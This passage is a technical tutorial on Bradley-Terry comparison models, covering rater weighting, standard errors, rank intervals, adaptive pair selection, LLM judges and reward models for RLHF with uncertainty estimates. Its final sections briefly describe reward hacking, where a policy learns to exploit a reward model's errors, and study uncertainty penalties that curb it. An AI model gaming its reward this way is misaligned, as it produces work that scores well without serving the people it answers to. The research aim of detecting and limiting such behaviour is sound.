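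4. Repeat until nothing changes.

With q = 0.8, choosing a 90% favourite counts as 0.88 of a win, and choosing the underdog counts as 0.44. No round can make the fit worse, but the procedure may stop at a local optimum.

The main test used ratings of 28 image-compression methods. Aczel and colleagues resampled the raters 10,000 times, and the table shows how often each model identified the top method on an official leaderboard.

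| Ratings | Rater quality | Bradley-Terry with a prior | Earlier rater model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened raters | 99.9% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| All | 99.3% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| Unscreened raters | 61.4% | 23.6% | 32.4% |

The gain is large for picking the winner but slight for the whole ranking. On the unscreened ratings, the rank correlation with the leaderboard was 0.843, compared with 0.837 for ordinary Bradley-Terry. Where raters were uniformly careful, the extra parameters brought little, and on one data set with five expert raters the ranking was slightly worse. The model also needs several raters and several comparisons from each, or it cannot tell good raters from bad. (Two of the authors worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation, and the company paid for the study that collected these ratings.)

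A rater's quality score measures agreement with the fitted ranking, so a careful rater with unusual taste looks the same as a careless one. At the lowest possible score, the model treats a rater's answers as coin tosses, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority ends up with almost no influence. That is reasonable when the question has a right answer, such as which image is closer to the original. For questions of taste, it effectively removes the minority from the data. Repeating questions to the same rater helps show whether a low score reflects carelessness or unusual taste.

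## Measure uncertainty and choose the next pair

In the running example, A's lead of 1.33 over C has a standard error of 0.60, calculated from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. The same calculation predicts how much each possible new comparison would reduce the standard error.

### Where the standard errors come from

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to an item's score is 1 − P for a win and −P for a loss. Differentiating again gives −P(1 − P) in both cases, so a comparison provides the same information, P(1 − P), whoever wins. For A against C, the information is 0.17. Computing the standard errors then takes four steps.

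1. For each pair, multiply the number of comparisons by P(1 − P) at the fitted scores. Call the result w_ij.
2. Build a matrix with −w_ij in row i and column j, and the total of item i's weights on the diagonal. This *information matrix* is the Λ of the Gaussian-process fit, computed at the maximum likelihood scores.
3. Like Λ, this matrix has no inverse, so delete the row and column of a reference item and invert the rest to get V, the approximate covariance matrix of the estimated scores.
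4. As before, the variance of i's lead over j is V_ii + V_jj − 2V_ij.

| Information | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.72 | −2.06 | −1.65 |
| B | −2.06 | 4.45 | −2.38 |
| C | −1.65 | −2.38 | 4.03 |

Deleting C's row and column leaves a two-by-two matrix whose inverse has 0.363 and 0.303 on its diagonal. The square roots of these entries, 0.60 and 0.55, are the standard errors of A's and B's leads over C. A 95% interval for A's lead extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.15 to 2.51, which corresponds to a 54% to 92% chance of beating C. Like the Laplace approximation, this interval is unreliable for items that have won or lost all or nearly all of their comparisons.

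### The comparisons as an electrical network

The information matrix is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, with each comparison counted as P(1 − P) instead of 1. The same matrix describes an electrical circuit in which a wire of conductance w_ij joins each compared pair. If one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j, the voltage between them equals their *effective resistance*. This resistance has the same formula as the variance of i's lead over j.

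Variances therefore follow the rules for circuits. Conductances add across parallel paths, and resistances (one divided by conductance) add along a path. The direct wire between A and C has conductance 1.65. The path through B has resistance 1/2.06 + 1/2.38 = 0.90, so its conductance is 1.11. The total conductance is 2.76, so the variance is 1/2.76 = 0.363. The path through B provides 40% of the information about how A and C compare.

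If the judges had never compared A with C, the fit would match the other two win rates exactly, and the variance would be 1/2.1 + 1/2.4 = 0.89. The standard error would rise from 0.60 to 0.94. E has no wires, so its resistance to every other item is infinite.

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) uses this correspondence to bound the errors of the estimated scores. The correspondence also helps in planning a study. Suppose 100 items have equal scores and the study allows 990 comparisons. If the items are arranged in a chain and each is compared ten times with the next, the estimated difference between the first and last items' scores has a standard error of 6.3. Spreading the 990 comparisons over random pairs reduces that standard error to about 0.65.

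Such shortcuts lose their value when the scores are far apart, because a comparison with a predictable winner provides little information. Once the favourite wins more than about 97% of the time, a fixed number of comparisons measures the lead more precisely if they go through an item halfway between the two than if they compare the two directly.

### Intervals for ranks

A rank depends on all the scores, so standard errors on separate scores don't give intervals for ranks. With scores that sum to zero, the 95% intervals for A and C just overlap, yet A's lead over C is 2.2 standard errors above zero. Checking more leads also makes false findings more likely. To give the three leads among A, B and C 95% coverage together, the Bonferroni correction widens each interval from ±1.96 to ±2.39 standard errors. No lead is as large as 2.39 standard errors, so by this stricter standard any order of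 the three is still possible.

The *bootstrap* gives rank intervals by repeating the whole analysis on resampled data:

1. For each pair, draw as many results as the judges gave, at random and with replacement, from that pair's own results.
2. Refit the scores and rank the items.
3. Repeat at least a thousand times, and take the middle 95% of each item's ranks.

The running example is small enough to work out exactly, because each pair has ten comparisons and the ranking depends only on total wins. Ties in the table are broken at random.

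| | First | Second | Third | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | 1 to 2 |
| B | 5% | 74% | 21% | 1 to 3 |
| C | 0.4% | 21% | 79% | 2 to 3 |

If each judge made many comparisons, the analyst should resample judges instead of single comparisons, since one judge's verdicts are not independent. The bootstrap also fails for D, which comes first in every resample because its only result is a win. For a large group of nearly equal items, the intervals can be too narrow because resampling treats chance gaps between the scores as real.

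A Bayesian fit handles D better. The analyst draws many sets of scores from the posterior, ranks the items in each draw and counts how often each item takes each place. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) samples the Bradley-Terry posterior by giving each comparison an extra random variable. Once these variables are fixed, the scores follow an exact Gaussian distribution, which is easy to sample. In a simulation with five items and 50 comparisons, the posterior identified the best and worst items with confidence but did not settle the order of two items with true values of 66 and 65.

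### What one more comparison is worth

An extra comparison adds P(1 − P) to the weight of the connection between the two items, so we can predict its effect on every variance before the judge answers. The last column below gives the expected information gain about all the scores jointly, in bits.

| Next comparison | Variance of A's lead over C | Total variance of the three scores | Information gained |
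|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.363 | 0.332 | 0 |
| A with C | 0.342 | 0.321 | 0.042 |
| A with B | 0.355 | 0.321 | 0.047 |
| B with C | 0.356 | 0.321 | 0.050 |

Comparing A with C is the best way to learn about those two items. All three pairs would reduce the total variance by almost the same amount. For information about the whole set of scores, comparing B with C is slightly better because they are the most closely matched. With a unit-variance prior on each score, comparing E with B, which would be E's first comparison, would provide roughly four times as much information as any of the three.

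### Separate doubt about the scores from noise in the choice

The simplest adaptive rule is to compare the pair whose result is hardest to predict. But a prediction can be 50% either because we don't know which item is better or because we know the two are equally good, so each judgment between them is random. Another answer helps much only in the first case.

*Bayesian active learning by disagreement* (BALD), which Houlsby and colleagues introduced along with their model for many users, makes this distinction. It chooses the pair with the largest value of

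H(average of P) − average of H(P)

where both averages are over the posterior distribution of the lead, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no result in bits. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the lead were known exactly, which comes from the judge's noise. The difference is the information that the answer is expected to give about the lead.

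With the normal link and a Gaussian posterior for the lead, with mean μ and standard deviation s, the formula is approximately

H(Φ(μ / √(s² + 1))) − (C / √(s² + C²)) × exp(−μ² / (2(s² + C²)))

where C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04, and leads are in units of the noise in a judgment.

| Lead (standard deviation) | Predicted chance of winning | First term | Second term | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
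| 0 (0.1) | 50% | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0 (2) | 50% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 2 (2) | 81% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

A rule based only on how unpredictable the result is would rank the first two pairs equally, although the second provides over a hundred times as much information. It would also rank the first pair above the third, when the third should rank higher.

The same quantity is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior. Computing it that way would take two trial updates for every candidate pair, one for each possible answer, or 9,900 updates for 100 items, whereas BALD needs only the current posterior. Once the leads are fairly well known, its value in nats is about half of P(1 − P) times the variance of the lead, so it agrees with the information matrix.

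Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD with up to 1,000 users per data set. For each user, they started with three to five comparisons and used each rule to choose ten more from a pool. The table gives the test errors of the model with shared functions.

| Data | BALD | Least predictable result | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 14.4% | 15.1% | 17.6% |
| Films | 16.3% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| UK election votes | 9.7% | 9.3% | 15.1% |
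| Metals in Swiss soil | 13.8% | 13.8% | 16.9% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty, even with the simpler rule, gives most of the gain over choosing them at random. Across three models and five data sets, BALD was significantly better than the simpler rule in nine of fifteen cases and significantly worse in two.

### When the simple rule wins and when it fails

Jayasinghe and colleagues compared six rules for choosing pairs in simulations with 5 to 25 items and 5 to 30 comparisons per item. They varied the noise in each item from almost zero to two thirds of the spread of the true scores, and ran every combination 50 times. One rule chose pairs at random and another avoided repeats, both without using earlier results. A third chose the pair whose result was least predictable. The other three calculated how each possible answer to the next comparison would change the ranking, the uncertainty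 about ranks or the separation between scores.

Choosing the pair with the least predictable result gave the most accurate rankings at every noise level except the highest, where looking ahead to the separation between scores did slightly better. At that level, with ten items and 100 comparisons, the typical ranking had three of the 45 pairs in the wrong order with looking ahead and four without, but choosing the least predictable result still gave more accurate probabilities for each item's rank. At the second-highest noise level, the rule that looked ahead to the uncertainty about ranks was the worst of the six, so choosing pairs at random did at least as well with much less computation.

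Jayasinghe and colleagues also replaced some of the answers with coin tosses. At the same second-highest noise level, again with ten items and 100 comparisons, the median error was almost the same with 30% coin tosses as with none. This suggests that the method tolerates careless judges. They propose that it could also save money on human judgments, but leaving out the coin tosses would save just as much without adding noise.

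Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study models in which the lead depends on features, and aim to predict the favourite in every pair. They argue that common designs waste comparisons because they account only for the width of each interval. *G-optimal* design reduces the widest interval, and *D-optimal* design reduces the overall volume of uncertainty. If the interval for a lead runs from 2 to 6, the favourite is already clear, but a much narrower interval from −0.5 to 0.7 includes zero, so the favourite is still in doubt.

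Their simple rule picks the pair with the largest *remaining uncertainty*:

half-width of the interval − size of the estimated lead

This is how far the interval must shrink to exclude zero. In the paper's example, each of d pairs depends on its own feature, and one lead is a small number ε while the rest are 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width needs d/ε² comparisons, because it keeps choosing pairs whose order is already settled, while the new rule needs d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 comparisons for the width rule and 200 for the new one.

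Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate method. They prove that, apart from logarithms and a fixed constant, the main term in the number of comparisons it needs is within a factor of about 1.2 of the minimum for any method if no true lead exceeds 2, and within a factor of about 19 if leads reach 5.

They tested this method on 100 simulated pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had large leads, and forty had leads below 0.1. With up to 20,000 comparisons, the method settled more pairs than any of five other rules. Choosing nearly tied pairs did much worse than every other rule, including random choice. The feature differences within the forty close pairs all pointed in almost the same direction, so comparing those pairs repeatedly gave little information about the other features. In the simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, by contrast, each item had its own score, and close pairs could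 involve any of the items. Choosing close pairs is therefore risky when features make many of them redundant, and mixing in some random pairs is a simple precaution.

### Standard errors after adaptive selection

The usual standard errors assume that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier answers. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite Bramley's 2015 warning that choosing pairs adaptively can inflate reliability statistics in educational assessment. These statistics estimate how much of the variation between scores is real.

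The normal approximation provably still holds in the long run for a fixed number of items if the choice of each pair depends only on past results, every pair keeps a positive share of the comparisons, and the average information per comparison converges. Purely adaptive rules can break the second condition. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, always choosing the pair with the least predictable result covered only 49% of the possible pairs. Choosing the pair at random for one comparison in five raised coverage to 72% without making the ranking noticeably worse.

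For smaller samples, Zhao and Jun collect a fresh answer for every comparison on the list after the adaptive rounds, because the confidence bound behind their more elaborate method requires a schedule fixed in advance. This roughly doubles the number of answers needed for those rounds, so it is worthwhile only if a decision depends on the guarantee. As a guide to when to stop, Jayasinghe and colleagues cite Kinnear and colleagues' 2025 review of 101 data sets, which suggests that about ten comparisons per item are usually enough for a reliable scale.

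### Buy comparisons or ratings

Ratings are quicker to give than comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a model called SCoRa, which treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score is the neutral point of the rating scale. The model estimates that score from the data.

Suppose two items have equal scores and each rating is a simple like or dislike. If both items are at the neutral point, measuring the gap between them with the same precision takes four times as many ratings as comparisons. If both are 4 above it, nearly every rating is a like, and it takes 57 times as many. So if one comparison takes as much effort as eight ratings, ratings are more efficient for middling items and comparisons are more efficient for the best ones.

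Fageot and colleagues simulated 100 items. When they chose pairs at random and gave every item equal importance, it made little difference whether the budget went to ratings, comparisons or both. A mixture worked best when a few items had extreme scores, errors on the best items counted most, and the ratings were collected first and used to direct comparisons towards highly rated items. In the clearest case, where the model's input also included which of five groups each item belonged to, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with ratings or comparisons alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave at least 10% of the budget to each worked about equally well.

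That case used a budget equivalent to 1,000 ratings per item, and Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that people can't give many independent ratings of the same thing. The comparisons-only plan also chose its pairs at random because it had no ratings to guide it. Some of the gain may come from choosing pairs well, and a first round of comparisons could also guide that choice.

The choice between comparisons and direct ratings changes again when language models are the judges. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge three collections of political texts, for instance by how negative a campaign advertisement was. When a model gave each text a mark from 1 to 9, the marks bunched on a few numbers, and one model gave most of the advertisements either 1 or 8. Fitting Bradley-Terry to the model's comparisons gave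 better scores, as did a *weighted rating*, which averages the nine marks, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

The table shows results for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, with five worked examples in the prompt. The benchmark is a Bradley-Terry fit to human comparisons of the same texts.

| Texts | Rank correlation: comparisons | Rank correlation: weighted ratings | Typical error: comparisons | Typical error: weighted ratings |
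|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negative advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding in Congress | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Weighted ratings ordered the texts at least as well as comparisons did and needed only one query per text. Comparisons gave more accurate distances between texts in two of the three collections, so they may be worth the extra queries when the size of the gaps matters. Weighted ratings require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

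The choice of pairs seemed to matter little for these judges. In an early test on the immigration texts, Licht and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons, either by adding texts or by adding links between them, and accuracy hardly changed, possibly because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and more comparisons by the same model can't average them out.

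## Train a reward model on preferences between responses

Developers of language models use scores mainly as a training signal, whereas in most of the earlier examples the scores were the end product. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people or other models compare responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns from these comparisons to score responses. Training then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. During this training the language model writes new responses that nobody has compared, so the reward model has to compute each score from the text.

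### The Bradley-Terry loss for a network

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability of a choice is still the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function. A neural network r replaces the free scores. Developers typically start from a language model that has already learned from examples of good responses. They replace its last layer with a linear layer that outputs one number, as *ToolRM* (2025) describes. The network produces a number at every token (a word or part of a word), and the standard recipe in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) keeps only the one at the final token.

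Training minimizes the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

This is the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. The last column of the table is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly one comparison pushes the two scores apart.

| Winner's score minus loser's | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
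| −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

Suppose a toy reward model uses two features. The first measures the quality of the response, and the second describes the prompt, so it is the same for both responses. The winner has features (2, 3), the loser has (1, 3), and the current weight on quality is 1. The score gap is 1 and the loss is 0.313. The gradient is the push, 1 − σ(1) = 0.269, times the difference in features, (1, 0), so a step size of 0.5 raises the quality weight by 0.5 × 0.269, to 1.13, and leaves the prompt weight unchanged. The gap becomes 1.13 and the loss falls to 0.279.

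### Learning from a disconnected graph

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with ranking language models in Chatbot Arena. The Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses have N/2 comparisons.

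With 40,000 comparisons, the comparison graph has 80,000 responses in 40,000 separate pairs. Fitting a free score to each response would fail because every winner is unbeaten, which makes the fitted gap in every pair infinite, and because nothing links one pair to another. Comparing more responses to each prompt would make the groups larger, but groups for different prompts would still be unconnected.

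A shared network can still learn because every comparison changes the same weights. In the toy example, two responses to another prompt have quality 4 and 2. Nobody has compared them, but the step also widens the gap between their scores from 2 to 2.27.

For a linear layer on fixed features, the comparisons determine all the weights exactly when the feature differences between winners and losers span the feature space. The estimates are also finite exactly when no set of weights, other than all zeros, gets every training pair right or tied. Otherwise the weights grow without limit, like D's score in the running example. There is no such simple test for a network that also learns its features, and its accuracy on new prompts depends on whether the features mean the same thing on those prompts.

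### Each prompt has a free offset

Adding any function of the prompt alone, c(x), to the reward r(x, y) changes the scores of both responses in a comparison by the same amount, so the gap between them and the loss stay the same. In the toy model, the weight on the prompt feature only adds such an offset, so no number of comparisons within prompts would determine it. A trained network still produces an offset for each prompt, which comes from the starting weights, the penalties and the way the network generalizes.

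Developers often add a penalty that centres the scores near zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, penalizes the square of r(x, winner) + r(x, loser). This penalty sets the scores' offset by convention. If both answers to one prompt are excellent and both answers to another are terrible, it still pulls each pair's average score towards zero.

To see when the offset matters, consider how the scores enter the training of the language model, called the *policy* in this setting. The usual objective rewards high scores but penalizes the policy π for moving away from the starting model π_ref. For one prompt, training maximizes

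average of r(x, y) under π − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and τ sets the strength of the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation is short.

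1. Solve the formula for the reward: r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x).
2. Put this into the objective, which becomes τ log Z(x) − τ × KL(π ‖ π*).
3. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π*.

Adding c(x) to the reward for every response to a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/τ), so the factor cancels. For example, if two responses start with equal probability and τ = 1, the best policy gives the first response a probability of 73% whether their scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

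Direct preference optimization (DPO) is also based on step 1. Substituting the expression from that step into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels Z(x), so developers can train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The offset also cancels in *best-of-N* sampling, which generates N responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It does not cancel when a developer compares scores across prompts. For example, keeping the top-scoring tenth of all responses for further training partly selects for prompts with high offsets, and a fixed cut-off is stricter for some prompts than for others. Two policies' average scores are comparable only if both policies answered the same prompts.

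Even when the offset doesn't change the best policy, it can add noise to the training steps. Some methods avoid this by subtracting the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

### The scale of the reward changes the penalty

Multiplying every score by s has the same effect on the best policy as dividing τ by s. A reward model whose score gaps are twice as large as they should be therefore effectively halves the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

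In an earlier example, two panels had the same taste, but one answered at random half the time. The score gap between two items was 1.39 for the panel that never answered at random and 0.62 for the other. If these items are responses that are equally likely before training and τ is 0.5, a policy trained on the first panel's scores gives the better response 94% of the time, and one trained on the second panel's scores gives it 78% of the time.

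Overfitting also changes the scale of the scores. A large network can often order every training pair correctly, and then the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow. To check the scale, a developer can fit a logistic regression with no intercept to held-out choices, using the predicted gap as the only feature. A coefficient of 0.5 means the gaps are twice as large as they should be. Multiplying all the scores by one number can't correct a scale that varies between prompts, for instance because judges are less consistent about some subjects.

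If no Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the judges saw as well as on which they preferred. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves this for reward models.

### What the theory of neural reward models guarantees

Sun, Shen and Ton prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can learn the right choice probabilities. The network receives a fixed *embedding* of each prompt and response, a list of d numbers from a language model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the error after n comparisons shrinks like

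n^(−s/(s + d))

where s is larger for smoother reward functions. The theorem assumes that the true score depends only on the embedding and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

With s = 2 and d = 2, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. With d = 20 it takes about 2,000 times as many, and real embeddings often have thousands of dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that the method works in principle but is little help in deciding how much data to collect. A bound that used the intrinsic dimension, as Lei and Shi's does for kernels, might be more encouraging.

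Sun and colleagues convert the error in probabilities to an error in score gaps by dividing it by the slope of the logistic link. This slope is close to zero when one response is much better than the other, so dividing by it greatly magnifies the error. They conclude that the compared responses should be fairly close in quality.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. If its scores are an increasing function of the true scores, it picks the same best response. They call this *order consistency*.

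The argument holds for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, but not for training with a penalty, which also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose three responses start with equal probability and have true scores of 0, 1 and 2. With τ = 1, the third response has a probability of 67% under the best policy. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same but the probability rises to 99.98%.

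The formal guarantee for order consistency is also weak when labels are noisy, so the support for the idea comes from the experiments. If 5% of labels are wrong, no model can agree with more than 95% of new labels. The proposition then guarantees at most that about 11% of pairs are in the right order, far fewer than guessing would get right.

The alternative is to drop the pairs and train an ordinary classifier on single responses, each labeled "won" or "lost". A response's score is its predicted log-odds of winning. Any classifier works, including decision trees. The method resembles ranking by win share, except that the classifier can score new responses.

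Like win shares, these scores depend on which responses are compared. If both responses to a prompt come from the same language model, their average chance of winning is one half, however well that model answers the prompt. The scores can therefore rank the responses to one prompt without showing which prompts received good answers.

### Experiments with more than 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues tested both approaches on two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned versions of each, generated the responses. An existing reward model labeled the preferences, with noise added to make 5% to 38% of the labels wrong. The new reward models were small networks or decision trees on fixed embeddings. For each test prompt, each new model selected the response it scored highest out of 500, and the existing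 reward model then scored that response.

The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley-Terry networks, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' advantage held with 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons and grew as the labels became noisier. Picking the best of 500 responses depends only on the order of their scores, not on the size of the gaps between them, so the test favours methods meant only to get the order right.

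Another experiment compared responses to different prompts. Such comparisons connect the separate groups in the graph, so the scores are determined up to a single constant shared by all prompts. They produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts, especially when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality. When the judge scored ten responses to each prompt and the experimenters paired the middle two, comparisons within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, but comparisons across prompts worked well. When they paired the best response with the worst, comparing across prompts made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps closer to those of the middle pairs, so comparisons within prompts are likely to have this problem in practice.

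People may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a recipe and a piece of legal advice. The simulated judge could always compare them because it gives every response a score. But if that judge was trained on comparisons within prompts, its comparisons across prompts partly reflect an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

### A linear reward head is a Gaussian process

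Let z be the embedding of a prompt and response, and let the score be a weighted sum of its entries, r = θᵀz. Give each weight in θ an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Any set of scores is then jointly Gaussian, with

covariance of two scores = zᵀz′ / λ

This is a Gaussian process with a *linear kernel*. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the same construction for rewards observed as numbers, where the posterior is exactly Gaussian. With comparisons, the Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of

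H = λI + sum over comparisons of P(1 − P) × (z_winner − z_loser)(z_winner − z_loser)ᵀ

The sum is the information matrix of the previous section, expressed in terms of features. H has one row per feature regardless of the number of comparisons, which makes the method practical for large data sets. But the method assumes the embedding is fixed and correct, so its uncertainty estimates don't account for qualities that the embedding leaves out.

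Suppose 100 comparisons in the toy model all have a feature difference of (1, 0) and a fitted gap of 1, and λ is 1. The quality weight then has a standard deviation of 0.22, but the prompt weight keeps its prior standard deviation of 1. The score of the winner, whose features are (2, 3), has a standard deviation of 3.0, nearly all of it from the undetermined offset. The winner's lead over the loser has a standard deviation of 0.22.

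As before, the uncertainty of the gap between two responses' scores should come from the full covariance matrix. *RewardUQ* instead gives each response its own interval and combines the top of one with the bottom of the other. With intervals of half a standard deviation each way, as it uses for this method, the winner's chance in the toy example would lie between 12% and 98%. Using half a standard deviation of the gap each way gives 71% to 75%.

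That paper replaces P(1 − P) with 1 so that updating H takes less compute, but this treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. In the toy example, it reduces the standard deviation of the gap from 0.22 to 0.10. The printed formulas also average the loss over comparisons when finding the weights but sum it when computing H, so the same λ corresponds to two different priors.

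### Other sources of uncertainty

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Main cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | Curvature of the loss in the output weights | One matrix with a row per feature | Takes the features as given |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between several networks | Training every network | The networks can share the same mistake |
| Mean and variance outputs | Inconsistent choices in the data | One extra output | More data don't reduce it |
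| Low-dimensional filtering | A Gaussian over a few directions in the space of weights | One small matrix, updated after each comparison | Little evidence on large language models |

**Ensembles** usually share one language model and train several small networks on its embeddings. Adding a constant to all of a network's scores doesn't change its predicted preferences, so networks can appear to disagree when they don't. If two networks give a response scores of 0 and 4 but agree on the score differences between responses, the standard deviation is 2.8 although their predictions are identical. *RewardUQ* centres the scores for this reason. It also keeps each network's weights near their random starting values so that the networks don't all converge to the same answer.

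**Networks with two outputs** give each response a mean score and a standard deviation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the normal link and divides the gap in means by √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the two responses' standard deviations. This is Thurstone's model with a different amount of noise for each item. Again, comparisons alone don't set the unit of the scores.

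*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logistic link and averages it over the two responses' Gaussian scores. If the mean gap is 1, the response with the higher mean has a 73% chance of being preferred without extra noise, but 65% if the gap has a standard deviation of 2. A gap of 0.61 without extra noise also gives 65%, so the two cases can't be distinguished from one pair. The model learns the noise from patterns across many responses. As the share of reversed training labels grew, the model's estimated uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should. An ensemble's uncertainty did not follow this pattern.

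**Filtering** updates the weights after each comparison without revisiting earlier ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) first trains a network briefly and finds the 200 directions in which its weights changed most. It then keeps a Gaussian distribution over positions along those directions and updates it with an extended Kalman filter, which uses a linear approximation of the choice model at each step. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, the method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble.

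### Tests of reward-model accuracy

*RewardUQ* compared a Bayesian linear layer, an ensemble of 20 small networks, an ensemble of eight lightly modified language models, and a DPO-based method that switches off random parts of the network to see how much its answers vary. The training sets had about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. On the main measure, a method scored higher for correct predictions in which the two responses' intervals didn't overlap, and lower for wrong ones.

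The Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings but scored lower than the ensemble of small networks on the smallest training set. The starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, on 26 million comparisons. The study did not use any of the reward models to train a policy.

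*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses last-layer uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. It draws one set of scores from the posterior and selects the response with the highest score. It then selects a second response that is strong, one whose chance of beating the first is uncertain, or one that balances the two criteria. The language model had 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and another reward model judged the responses in place of humans.

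| Comparisons | Runs | Random pairs | Best active rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 54.9% | 63.5% |

The figures are accuracies on held-out comparisons. All five settings of the rule beat random pairs in both tests, so the gain doesn't depend on picking the best setting after seeing the results. The size of the gain is less certain, because the larger test had a single run and random selection became slightly less accurate there with more data. With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting picked strong rivals and gave no weight to uncertainty.

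Cercola and colleagues also compared their approach with an ordinary Gaussian process on a standard optimization problem. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. Those comparisons involve at most 1,300 points, whose covariance matrix takes about 14 megabytes, so the implementation probably caused the failure.

### Effects on the trained language model

Evidence that better uncertainty estimates improve the trained policy is mixed. It is most favourable when training uses the estimates to give uncertain scores less weight. A policy trained for too long on an imperfect reward model often learns to exploit the reward model's errors, which is called *reward hacking*, and those errors should be more common where the reward model's uncertainty is high.

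Sun, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the uncertainty from each score while training a policy with 3 billion parameters. Another language model judged the policy's answers against those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the highest win rate during training and the step where it occurred.

| Reward model | Highest win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 49.1% | 640 |
| Average of five | 47.0% | 896 |
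| Lowest score of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| Average of five, minus a penalty for disagreement | 47.8% | 896 |
| Mean and variance, with penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly raised the peak, while the new method delayed the decline and raised the peak. Without the uncertainty penalty, the new method performed about like Bradley-Terry, so the gain came from using the uncertainty, not from more accurate scores. A penalty five times as strong prevented the policy from learning a stable strategy.

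This method measures a response's uncertainty by the average overlap between its score distribution and those of other responses. Because these include responses to other prompts, the measure depends on the prompt offsets, which is a potential weakness. A response whose mean is far above all the others also gets a small penalty, because it overlaps little with them, even though an unusually high score may be a sign of reward hacking.

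*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) takes a related approach, giving less weight to unreliable scores during training. It reports less reward hacking and better responses on three preference datasets. In the control tasks of Zhou and Biyik, by contrast, policies trained on different reward models performed similarly, even though some of the models predicted preferences better than others.

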